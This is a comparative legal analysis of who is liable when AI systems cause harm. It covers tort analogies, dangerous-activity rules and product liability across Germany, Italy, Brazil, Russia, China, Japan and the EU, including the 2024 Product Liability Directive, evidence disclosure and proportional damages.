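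Many German scholars would apply § 831 to AI by analogy, and the wording is less of an obstacle than it seems. A robot follows instructions and forms part of the employer's organisation, as an assistant under § 831 must. The assistant must have acted unlawfully but need not be at fault, so it doesn't matter that a machine can't be blamed. Some object that a machine can't "act", since an act requires conscious control. Mayrhofer does not find this decisive, because it is unsettled whether people act freely.

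Applying these rules to AI doesn't require giving it legal personality, as *It's Not the Robot's Fault!* (Smith and Neznamov, 2019), a comparison of Russian and American law, points out. People are liable for harm done by their animals, which aren't legal persons either. The Hangzhou court said that an AI system can't be a company's agent, but that statement concerned whether the system could make a binding promise, so it doesn't rule out the employee analogy.

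Mayrhofer nevertheless rejects the analogy for two main reasons. Section 831's presumption that the employer was careless exists because employers usually know their employees. An employer can ask employees what they would do, watch them work and predict from one mistake what the next might be. This takes little expertise, since everyone has some understanding of people. The owner of a small cleaning firm can't question her robot and may learn nothing from watching it. A specialist firm that trains its own systems is in a better position, but § 831 does not distinguish between experts and lay people.

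The other reason concerns the employee's unlawful act, which triggers the presumption. A court can judge a porter by what a careful person would have done, and it could judge a cleaning robot that way if the robot does a human cleaner's job in nearly the same way. But many systems do things no person could, such as noticing changes in a machine that are too slight for an engineer to detect, and there is no human standard for how often such a system should be right. AI also makes different mistakes. Changes to a traffic sign that are too slight for a person to notice can cause a system to misread it. Ignoring a sign in plain view suggests that a driver is careless in general, but the same error by a system that otherwise causes fewer accidents suggests very little about the firm that chose it.

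These objections are persuasive about § 831, because its purpose is to draw a conclusion about the employer's own care. They have less force in countries where an employer is liable however careful it was. A French hospital would be liable for a porter even if it had known nothing about him, so a French court would not need to suppose that the hospital knew its robot well. The court would still need a standard for the robot's conduct, since a French employer is generally liable only if the employee was at fault. It could compare the robot with a careful porter moving the trolley or, where there is no human equivalent, with other systems of the same type.

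Treating AI like an employee would help victims most in countries where employers are liable even without being at fault. In Germany, it would only shift to the business the burden of proving that it took care. According to Mayrhofer, German employers are liable for the mistakes of their assistants, human or artificial, only if they were at fault themselves, and an analogy would not change that.

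Often no analogy is necessary, because a person acts on the system's output before any harm occurs. If a letting agency's clerk rejects an applicant on the strength of an obviously unreliable report, the clerk may be at fault, and the ordinary rule on employees applies to the agency. Mayrhofer discusses staff who rely on a system too much and staff who ignore it when it is right, and argues that an employer's duties of care extend to coordinating people and machines. The analogy would fill the gap left when a business removes the clerk and lets the system decide.

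German scholars have also considered § 832, which makes parents and others with a legal duty to supervise a child liable for the child's harmful acts unless they supervised properly. An AI system that keeps learning after installation resembles a minor, but the rule requires a statutory duty to supervise, and in general no statute imposes one on users of AI. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Mayrhofer, writing when the Act was still a draft, doubted that its wording was specific enough to create such a duty.

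### When is using AI a dangerous activity?

Some legislatures have written a general rule on dangerous activities, which reduces the need for analogy. Judges only have to decide whether a new activity falls under the rule.

| Rule | Activities covered | How the defendant escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 2050 | Dangerous by nature or because of the means used | Proof that it took all suitable measures to avoid the harm |
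| Brazil, Article 927, sole paragraph | Normally carried on by the defendant and risky by nature for the rights of others | A break in the causal link, such as an outside event |
| Russia, Article 1079 | Sources of increased danger, with an open list of examples | Force majeure or the victim's intent |
| China, Articles 1236 to 1244 | Highly dangerous operations, most of them listed | Depends on the activity |

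Russia's rule on dangerous activities seems the easiest to apply to AI. The examples in Article 1079 include vehicles, machinery, high-voltage electricity and explosives, and the list ends with the equivalent of "etc.". In 2010 the Russian Supreme Court explained that the category covers any activity that makes harm more likely because people can't fully control it, and that judges may add to the examples. Smith and Neznamov apply the rule to what they call cyberphysical systems, meaning software and hardware that together act on the physical world.

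Smith and Neznamov suggest two ways in which using an AI system could qualify as a dangerous activity under Russian law, at least while the technology is new. The same activity may already count as dangerous when a person does it, as driving does. Or the system itself may pose an increased danger because nobody can fully control it. In Russia, a careful user could therefore be liable if the system hurt a passer-by, even if it performed as well as anyone could reasonably expect. The manufacturer probably would not be, since Smith and Neznamov find that neither Russian nor American courts make manufacturers pay for harm from products that performed reasonably. They suggest that Russia refine its criteria for dangerous activities with such systems in mind.

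A lack of control can't be enough by itself to make something a source of increased danger, or almost every trained model would qualify. Mayrhofer makes the same point about German law using tree roots, which can break up a pavement in ways nobody can foresee or prevent, yet no one is strictly liable for trees. Strict liability is justified only if a risk goes beyond what people ordinarily put up with.

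Italy's Article 2050 presumes fault, but Italian judges have accepted the defence so rarely that the result is close to strict liability. They have applied the article to gas cylinders, hunting and blood products, and in 2009 the Court of Cassation applied it to making and selling cigarettes. In the cases on blood products and cigarettes, the harm appeared long after the product had left the maker. An Italian claimant could therefore argue that releasing an AI model is dangerous in the same way, if the model's ordinary use can cause serious harm.

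Italian law has also treated a purely digital activity as dangerous. Until 2018, data protection law applied Article 2050 to anyone who harmed others by processing personal data. A claimant such as the rejected flat applicant could cite this to show that the danger does not have to be physical. The defendant could reply that it took an express provision to bring data processing under the rule, and that the legislature repealed that provision when it adapted Italian law to the EU's data protection rules.

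Brazil's rule is worded more broadly, because it covers risk to other people's "rights", which include privacy and reputation as well as life and property. A conference of Brazilian judges and scholars proposed in 2002 to limit it to activities that burden particular people more than the rest of society. A spell checker would not meet this test, but facial recognition in a shopping centre might if its errors fell mostly on one group of customers.

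The closest Brazilian precedent shows how judges may avoid the question. In 2014 the Superior Court of Justice ruled that credit scoring, in which a statistical formula rates how likely someone is to repay a loan, is lawful. It added that the firms involved may be jointly and strictly liable if a lender refuses credit because of wrong or outdated data, or if the score relies on excessive or sensitive information. The statute on credit records already provided for strict liability, so the court did not have to decide whether scoring people is a risky activity.

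China's Article 1236 makes anyone who carries on highly dangerous operations liable for the harm, and the articles after it cover specific hazards, including nuclear plants, aircraft, explosives, high-voltage equipment and high-speed railways. Scholars disagree over whether judges can use Article 1236 alone for an operation that the later articles don't mention. If they can, it is the only way to impose strict liability without a more specific provision. Operating a factory robot could plausibly qualify, but the argument is difficult because the Opinions of September 2026 require a statute to provide clearly for strict liability.

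In all four countries, the AI systems most likely to count as dangerous activities are those that move heavy objects, carry dangerous substances or fly over people, mostly because the same work is dangerous without AI. A dangerous-activity rule helps victims much less when the system makes an activity safer. The company that uses AI to find blades in bags has reduced the danger to consumers, so a judge who compared the new process with the old one would be unlikely to call it a dangerous activity. A consumer who finds a blade that the system missed would have to rely on the ordinary rules on fault and defective products.

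## Is AI software a product?

The consumer who found a blade in a bag can sue the bag's maker under product liability. If the inspection software is also a product, she can sue its developer without proving fault. If it is a service, she must prove fault or bring her case under one of the civil code's special rules.

Even under product liability, the victim must show that the product was defective, not just dangerous. A cook who cuts a finger on a sharp kitchen knife has no claim against its maker, but would have one if the blade flew off the handle.

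### Japan: only movable things

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 defines a product as a manufactured or processed movable, and the Civil Code treats only tangible objects as things. A program that a customer downloads or uses online is therefore not a product. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry concludes that the Act does not apply to AI or other software by itself but can apply to a product that contains software.

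Suppose the steering software in a delivery robot fails and the robot runs over a pedestrian's foot. A defect in the software makes the robot defective, so she can sue the company that made or imported the robot without proving negligence. The firm that wrote the software has not made a movable, so to sue that firm she must prove negligence under Article 709. The case is harder if the software runs on a distant server and sends the robot its commands, because the robot's maker could then argue that the robot had no defect and correctly carried out a faulty command.

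The Act also depends on delivery, the point at which the manufacturer hands the product over. It is therefore hard to apply to a robot that was safe when delivered but became dangerous after an online update, especially since the update is not a movable. The pedestrian might then have to prove negligence even against the robot's maker.

A motorist who followed a navigation system onto a narrow road in Fukushima sued for both product liability and negligence. The case failed on causation, so the judgment gives little guidance on when bad output makes a device defective.

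### China: made for sale

China's Product Quality Law defines products as goods processed or manufactured for sale. It excludes construction projects but doesn't require a product to be movable or tangible, so the definition could include software. Article 1202 of the Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products but doesn't define "product."

The Hangzhou Internet Court held that a general chatbot was not a product. Only one of its reasons, that the chatbot had no specific use to test it against, concerned what a product is. The others, such as the burden on the industry, were reasons against imposing strict liability.

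The Hangzhou ruling's reasoning about testing doesn't apply to all AI. A program that only looks for blades in X-ray images has one purpose, and engineers can count how many it misses. A judge could therefore call it a product without contradicting the ruling. But the Supreme People's Court's Opinions of September 2026 require a clear statutory basis for strict liability, and a definition of "product" that doesn't mention software is a weak basis.

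Chinese courts treat AI built into goods differently. *Product Liability and Safety* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026), a chapter for legal practitioners, describes a case from Huaihua, in Hunan province, in which a consumer bought an electric car partly because of the seller's claims about its automatic emergency braking. The braking had substantial limitations. The manual warned that the system only assisted the driver, but the court found an unreasonable danger because the system fell short of what a consumer could reasonably expect. The case is now in the People's Court Case Database as a reference for other judges.

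In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, warnings helped the provider win because a warning is evidence of care under the fault rule. In the Huaihua case, the seller's advertising had raised expectations about safety, and a sentence in the manual did not lower them.

The law is less clear on general chatbots built into physical products. A talking toy that persuades a child to put a coin in a socket is certainly a product, but its speech comes from the kind of system that the Hangzhou court refused to treat as a product. The Huaihua ruling suggests that a court would ask whether parents could expect the toy to be safe, regardless of where its words came from.

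### The EU: software by name

Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the European Union's 1985 product liability directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, settled the question by defining a product as any movable and expressly including software, whether it is on a device, in the cloud or available by subscription. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and the preamble mentions AI providers in particular.

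Information is not a product under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, so the directive doesn't cover the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, its developer will probably rely on this ruling. That argument is weaker than the newspaper's, because the court separated the advice from the printed paper that carried it, while a chatbot's function is to generate answers.

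A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to prevent that damage is a reason to find the product defective. The consumer with the blade could therefore argue that the inspection software had failed to serve its only purpose, and the developer would answer that nobody is entitled to expect it to catch every blade.

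The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive continues to apply to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covers products placed on the market on 9 December itself. Hungary's law and Austria's draft close this gap by including that day.

A hosted service that a developer launched in 2025 stays under the old rules until the developer modifies it substantially. Where no more specific safety rules apply, a modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates or increases a danger. A new model with new abilities might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

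### Which harms the directive covers

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user could have a claim if a defective companion chatbot made their depression worse. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work.

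Compensation also covers lost data, but only if the owner doesn't use the data professionally at all. Suppose a defective program makes a freelance photographer's laptop overheat and burn. If the photographer also uses the laptop privately, the program's manufacturer must pay for the laptop. It doesn't have to pay for lost pictures taken for clients, or for lost holiday photographs if a free backup exists.

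Claimants no longer bear the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*, a post for small Austrian businesses). Neither a contract nor a national law may cap or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Victims can also get money for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

The list of harms is exhaustive. The preamble confirms that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. Injury to reputation isn't on the list either, so the Munich publishers could not have claimed under the directive even if they had been natural persons.

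| What happens | Does the directive cover it? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg | Yes, if the robot was defective | Fault or keeper liability |
| A faulty update deletes family photographs | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge | Contract or fault |
| The same update deletes a firm's customer records | No | Contract or fault |
| A chatbot's false answer costs a user money | No | Contract or fault, though § 823(1) in Germany doesn't protect purely financial interests |
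| An AI summary calls a shop a scam | No | Injunction or fault |
| A screening program rejects a flat applicant because of her origin | No | Discrimination law, data protection law or fault |

Under the directive, a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

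The AI liability directive that the European Commission withdrew in 2025 would have made fault claims easier for some of these harms. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right thought the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. The comparison works best for harms that the new product rules already cover. The dispute is mainly about the other harms, which national law will continue to govern unless the Commission proposes new liability rules.

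### Whom the victim can sue

The manufacturer is liable wherever it is based. If it is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer and any authorised representative (someone in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out particular tasks). If there is neither, a firm that stores, packs or ships the product can be liable. If the victim can't identify any of these in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace that appears to the average consumer to supply the product itself.

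This chain suits physical goods shipped from abroad. A developer in California or Shanghai that sells access to a chatbot through its own website may have no importer, and no company stores or ships the product. The authorised representative is a more promising defendant. The AI Act requires many developers outside the EU to appoint one, and the new directive's definition seems wide enough to include these representatives, but no court has yet decided the point.

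There is often a European company closer to the victim. A firm counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's AI system or builds a foreign model into its own product. If the model is a defective component, the victim can claim the full amount from either the firm or the model's developer. A small software company may agree with the firm using its component that the firm won't try to recover the compensation from it, but this doesn't affect the victim's rights.

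A business that only uses AI is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT and remains liable for mistakes under the ordinary rules. The letting agency that screens applicants is in the same position. But a warehouse company that builds robots for its own use counts as a manufacturer and becomes liable once it puts them into service.

### Open-source software and updates

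The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a student publishes a free, open-source route planner as a hobby and a robot maker builds it into a robot it sells, the robot maker, not the student, is liable for the planner's defects.

Software can be commercial even if it costs nothing. The European Parliament and Council treat software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the open-source exception. The same doubt applies to a large AI company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Some companies publish a model but restrict what others may do with it. Such a model may not be open source, because the exception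 requires that users can freely use, modify and share the software.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they had placed the product on the market. The directive removes this defence for software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. It is therefore liable if an update makes a robot dangerous, or if the robot becomes dangerous because the manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update, and such cases fit the Japanese Act badly.

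The directive doesn't create a separate duty to supply updates, and a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim carelessly ignored one. The manufacturer is no less liable to the victim if a hacker exploited the defect. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period, and an AI system's continued learning can cause such a modification.

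### Which states met the deadline

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass their national laws, and at least four had done so by early December. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Croatia and Lithuania had followed by August 2026, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a tracker that the law firm Covington keeps up to date.

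Germany was the fourth. The government sent parliament its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), after the chamber representing the federal states commented on it in January. Parliament scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), the law takes effect on 9 December and is the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989.

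Sweden chose a late starting date for its new product liability law. The government presented the bill on 15 October (Regeringskansliet's *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026)), and a parliamentary committee backed it on 19 November. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives the proposed starting date as 1 January 2027 and the planned date of the final vote as 25 November. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft had still not become a government bill by 4 December.

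The law firm Faegre Drinker's June 2026 survey, *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, found no significant public progress on transposition in thirteen states, including France, Belgium and Spain. Two of them, Lithuania and Cyprus, had made progress by August.

| State | Latest reported position | Notable choice in the law or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted, December 2025 | Development-risk defence, with limits for medicines |
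| Croatia, Lithuania | Adopted by August 2026 | Croatia keeps the development-risk defence |
| Germany | Passed, October 2026 | Development-risk defence, except for genetic engineering |
| Sweden | Bill before parliament, November 2026 | Development-risk defence |
| Finland | Bill published by August 2026 | No development-risk defence |
| Denmark | Bill published by August 2026 | Distributors must prove they were not at fault |
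| Netherlands | Bill published by August 2026 | No express requirement that doctors recognise psychological harm |
| Austria | Ministry draft, December 2026 | Replaces the whole product liability act of 1988 |
| France, Belgium | No significant public steps by June 2026 | Not yet known |

The difference between national laws that matters most for AI is whether they allow the development-risk defence. Under this defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The developer of a model with a flaw that no test could have revealed would therefore escape liability in Germany but not in Finland. The directive lets states keep older rules that exclude the defence.

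Other differences may be unlawful. The directive forbids states from protecting victims more or less than it does, except where it gives them a choice. According to Faegre Drinker, Sweden and Finland nevertheless proposed a lower threshold for one of the rules that help victims prove their claims. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

It is also unsettled how far Germany's own fault rules still apply alongside the new law. The directive preserves national claims based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. A victim who sues a developer under § 823 for carelessly releasing a bad model relies on the developer's fault, but the claim also involves the model's defect. If such a claim can't be brought alongside one under the new law, the presumption of manufacturer fault, which German judges developed after the fowl pest case, would lose much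 of its importance for injuries and property damage.

If a state misses the deadline, a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as the wording allows. The state may also have to compensate a victim who loses out because of the delay. Interpreting existing law to cover software is easier in France than in Belgium. The French Civil Code defines a product as any movable, and the justice ministry told parliament in 1998 that this included software. Belgium's definition is limited to tangible things, so a developer there has a better argument that software is not covered.

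## How can a victim prove an AI claim?

A victim with a good legal basis for her claim can still lose because she can't prove the facts. Under fault liability she must prove carelessness, and under product liability a defect. Under presumed fault and keeper liability she doesn't have to prove either, but she must still prove that the AI system caused her injury.

If a consumer cuts her hand on a blade that inspection software missed, the X-ray image, the software's log, the test results and the update records all belong to the inspection company or the developer. METI expects this to be the usual situation, and adds that lawyers need technical expertise to make sense of such material. In the explanatory text of its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which never became law, the European Commission similarly warned that victims of AI may face such high upfront costs that they never sue.

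Even complete records may not be enough, because they may show how often the software misses a blade but not whether better software would have caught this one.

### Making the developer hand over its records

A Japanese court can order the holder of a document to produce it, under Articles 220 and 223 of the Code of Civil Procedure. If a party to the case refuses, or destroys the document to keep it from the other side, the court may accept the opponent's account of what it contained. If the opponent could hardly prove a fact without the document, the court may also accept that fact as true. If the inspection company refused to hand over its retesting records, for example, a judge could conclude that it had never retested the software.

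If a party to the case disobeys the order, the court can treat the victim's account as true, but it can only fine a third party, by at most 200,000 yen. A consumer who sues only the inspection company therefore has little leverage over the developer, which gives her a reason to sue both.

A developer will usually object that the records contain trade secrets. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2008 that judges must weigh the harm disclosure would do to the holder against the nature of the case and the need for the document as evidence. A serious injury and a lack of other evidence therefore favour the victim. Documents written purely for a firm's internal use can also be exempt, but METI expects trade secrets to be the more common dispute.

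Firms may also settle to avoid disclosure. METI's study group was concerned that society would then lose information it needs to make AI safer. It suggested coordinating civil procedure with regulators' powers to collect information.

European courts have disagreed about how much firms can keep secret, as Cristina Frattone points out in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit bureau keep its scoring formula secret. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice gave people more access to such information, in a case against the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under EU data protection law, a person can demand an explanation of how an automated decision about her used her data. A firm that pleads trade secrets must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's. The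 flat applicant rejected by a screening program could use this right before deciding whether to sue, but a pedestrian knocked down by a robot usually could not, because the robot made no decision about her as a person.

French law offers a more general way to obtain evidence before a trial starts. Under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can order an expert inquiry or a search for documents if the applicant has a legitimate reason. German judges can order a party to produce documents that one of the parties has referred to, but this rule is harder to use for a victim who doesn't know what documents exist.

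### China's rule on training records

Under a rule that China's Supreme People's Court has adopted for copyright cases, the rights holder must first show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data sources, its training process and how the model works, with scientific backing if necessary. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily that outsiders can't obtain this evidence because the technology is complex and opaque.

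Suppose an image generator produces a figure that closely resembles an illustrator's character. The illustrator can compare the two pictures, but only the developer knows whether her drawings were in the training data. Under the rule, the developer must say whether they were if it wants to deny copying.

Li's reason applies equally to someone injured by a robot, but the court tied the rule to copyright, and Zhao also describes it only for copyright cases. A judge who extended the rule could not presume fault, because the Opinions allow that only where a statute clearly provides for it. Requiring a firm to produce its records is a milder step than presuming it was careless, so an extension may be possible. Outside copyright cases, claimants can use a general rule of Chinese evidence law. If a party holds evidence and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may accept that its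 contents are unfavourable to that party.

The Opinions don't address whether training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful, because the drafters disagreed strongly about it. The records may therefore prove that a developer used the illustrator's drawings without settling whether that was lawful. For face-swapping and voice cloning, the drafters recognised that victims struggle to collect evidence and responded with faster injunctions, according to 人民法院报.

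### When judges may infer carelessness

Japanese judges have long helped patients and neighbours of polluting industries by inferring negligence from facts these plaintiffs could prove. METI considers which of these inferences might apply to AI.

The presumption that is easiest to transfer to AI concerns instructions. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a doctor who ignores the precautions in a medicine's package insert is presumed negligent if an accident results, unless the doctor had a good reason. A warehouse company that ran a robot on wet floors against the developer's instructions would be in much the same position. The victim would only need to produce the manual and prove that the floor was wet.

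In 1957 and 1964, Japan's Supreme Court ruled on cases in which patients' injection sites had become infected. It allowed judges to find that the doctor had either used a bad solution or failed to disinfect something properly, without deciding which. This worked because every likely explanation was the same doctor's fault. If an AI system's error could have come from either the developer's training data or the customer's careless settings, the same reasoning wouldn't show which firm was negligent.

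A third line of reasoning comes from a 1994 lawsuit to stop the construction of a barrage on the Nagara River. The Gifu District Court thought it fair for the defendant, which held the safety data, to first prove on adequate grounds that the barrage was safe. This would be the most valuable inference for AI victims because it puts the initial burden of proof on whoever has the data. But it comes from one district court, in a case about preventing future harm.

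METI says that such inferences are exceptions and that judges can't automatically apply them to AI cases. It would consider them where life or physical safety is at risk, where the defendant broke a specific duty, where experience points to carelessness, or where uncertainty is high. Experience is a weaker basis for inferring carelessness with AI than with injections. An infected injection site suggested that somebody had been careless, but software that works by probabilities makes some mistakes even when everyone has taken care.

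### When judges may infer a defect

In product liability cases, Japanese courts have accepted a simpler inference. The victim proves that she used the product in the ordinary way and that something abnormal happened and caused the harm. She doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the product. The Sendai High Court used this approach in 2010 for a mobile phone that had burned its owner.

METI thinks the approach can work for robots. A robot would be in ordinary use if it was working in roughly the conditions and the way its manufacturer specified. If it then lunged at somebody for no apparent reason, a court could easily call that abnormal. But if it swerved into a worker while avoiding a fallen box on a crowded floor, the worker might have to prove that the robot departed from its intended design. The more varied a machine's normal behaviour, the harder it is to recognise an abnormality.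 The law professor Tomotaka Fujita, whom METI cites, similarly argues that because no self-driving car can prevent every accident, the victim must show that the car should have prevented this one.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new law on defective products, sets fixed rules for disclosing evidence. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. They can also make the defendant present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would be useful for long system logs. A defendant that needs evidence from the claimant can ask for it in the same way.

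The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of that defect. Article 10(4) adds a wider rule for complex technology, and the directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example. A claimant who would still have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure need only show that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

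METI's study group concluded that Japanese law needs a doctrine that can address technical complexity directly, and Article 10(4) is a good model. But the directive's scope limits its value, because someone whose only loss from AI is financial or reputational can't use any of these rules.

### When the only evidence is a percentage

METI gives an example in which a company uses inspection software that detects only 70% of foreign objects, when a careful company would have used software that detects 90%. The software misses an object, and a consumer is hurt. The victim can prove that the company was careless but cannot prove that better software would have prevented the injury.

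Suppose 100 bags each contain a blade. The software in use misses 30 of them, and the better software would have missed only 10 of those 30, catching the other 20. If each of the 30 missed blades injures one person, each victim has a two-thirds chance of having been hurt because of the company's carelessness, but nobody can tell which 20 were.

Whether a victim wins depends on how sure the judge has to be. Japanese law requires a "high degree of probability", which falls short of scientific certainty. Lawyers often put it at around 80%, though the courts have set no figure. Chinese courts also look for a high probability, and German judges generally have to be convinced. In Quebec, Article 2804 of the Civil Code requires only that a fact be more probable than not, and Italian civil courts apply a similar test to causation. A third possibility is proportional damages, where the court multiplies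 the loss by the probability that the defendant caused it.

The table assumes that each person lost 3 million yen and has no evidence of causation except the percentages.

| Approach | Each of the 30 receives | The company pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Nothing | Nothing |
| More likely than not | 3 million yen | 90 million yen |
| Proportional damages | 2 million yen | 60 million yen |

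The company's carelessness caused 20 injuries, worth 60 million yen, and only proportional damages make it pay that total. But the 20 people better software would have protected each receive a third too little, and the other 10 each receive 2 million yen for injuries they would have suffered anyway.

In the EU, the consumers might do better by suing the software's developer under the new product liability law. If the court accepted that the software was defective and that the causal link was excessively difficult to prove, a two-thirds chance would probably count as "likely", and each could recover in full.

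The more-likely-than-not test can also leave everyone without compensation. METI cites an American example from law professor Mark Geistfeld, in which a self-driving car crashes three times in 10,000 trips and a design defect causes one of the three crashes. The chance that the defect caused any one victim's crash is then one in three. All three victims would lose under either threshold, while proportional damages would give each a third of their own loss. Statistics alone can satisfy the more-likely-than-not test only if the carelessness or defect more than doubled the risk.

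### Turning a percentage into evidence about one person

The two-thirds figure in the inspection example is the lowest possible. The better software misses only 10 blades in total, so it must catch at least 20 of the 30. If the two programs' mistakes were unrelated, it would catch about 27, and a 90% chance might satisfy even a Japanese court. The victim therefore has a strong reason to find out how far the mistakes overlap.

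An expert could run the X-ray image through several programs that meet the 90% standard. If they all find the blade, the victim has evidence about her own case. But the result could also go against her, because even good software is more likely to miss a blade hidden behind part of the bag, as in METI's main inspection example. The test is possible only if the company has kept the image, so an early order to preserve evidence is valuable.

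Japanese courts already combine statistics with facts about the individual. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted that X-ray treatment had caused a patient's skin cancer. It relied on statistics linking radiation with cancer, on the timing and amount of the treatment, and on the fact that the cancer appeared only where the patient had been treated.

Where no such facts are available, courts in a few Japanese cases have awarded proportional damages. The cases concern Minamata disease, mercury poisoning from seafood contaminated by a chemical company's waste. Some people had symptoms but did not meet the official criteria for the disease. In 1992 the Tokyo District Court noted that autopsies had found the disease in 19 (27%) of 71 people whose applications the authorities had rejected. The court thought it unfair for the plaintiffs alone to bear the limits of medical knowledge, so it took the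 probability of the disease into account when setting damages. In 1994 the Osaka District Court went further, assigning each plaintiff a probability of 40%, 30%, 20% or 15% based on their symptoms and multiplying a base sum by it.

METI thinks these judgments have limited relevance because they depended on pollution and the state of medicine, and because it would be hard to estimate the probability that an AI output caused the damage. The study group did not rule out the method where statistics are the only clue. The difficulty also varies with the system. An engineer can run inspection software on thousands of test images and measure its error rate more reliably than a court could infer mercury poisoning from symptoms, but it is harder to measure how often a chatbot's bad advice leads people to harm themselves.

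In medical cases, Japanese courts may also award a sum for the loss of a substantial possibility of survival, even if the claimant can't show that proper treatment would probably have saved the patient. METI would be cautious about using this approach for AI, because it requires the interest at stake to be as serious as life or health.

French courts go further. In medicine and other fields, they treat the loss of a real chance as a loss in itself and award a share of the full damages. A French judge could ask how likely the consumer would have been to avoid the blade with the better software. Belgium's new Book 6 also provides for partial compensation, in proportion to probability, when it is uncertain whether the harm would have occurred without the fault. But the Supreme Court of Canada refused in 1991 to compensate a Quebec patient for a lost chance, so a victim in Quebec generally receives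 full damages or nothing.

Chinese law also divides damages, but only among parties who are liable. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, firms that separately contribute to the same harm pay according to their responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine their shares. Shen Weixing told 央视新闻 that this rule applies to accidents involving cars with assisted driving. It doesn't help a victim who can't prove that any of the firms caused her injury.

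### The EU directive that never became law

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, together with a revision of product liability law. The AI directive was meant to help victims who had to prove fault under national law, and it covered any harm that national law recognised, including discrimination and invasions of privacy.

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. A victim could have asked for this even before suing, if the firm had already refused her request. She would have needed enough evidence to make her claim plausible. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

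Article 4 would have let courts presume causation in some cases. Suppose a developer trains recruitment software, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, on data full of errors, and the software rejects a qualified applicant. If she showed that the data fell short of the Act's quality standards, that this was reasonably likely to have influenced the software, and that the rejection harmed her, the court would have presumed that the bad data led to the rejection. The developer could then have tried to prove otherwise.

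The presumption had many exceptions. It didn't apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, it applied only if the court thought proof excessively difficult. People who used AI privately were mostly exempt. Breaching a paperwork duty, such as failing to register a system, did not trigger the presumption because the breach could not have affected the output. The preamble also excluded harm from a human decision that AI had only informed. Frattone criticises this exclusion because people often follow AI recommendations without checking them properly, though courts could have interpreted the exclusion narrowly.

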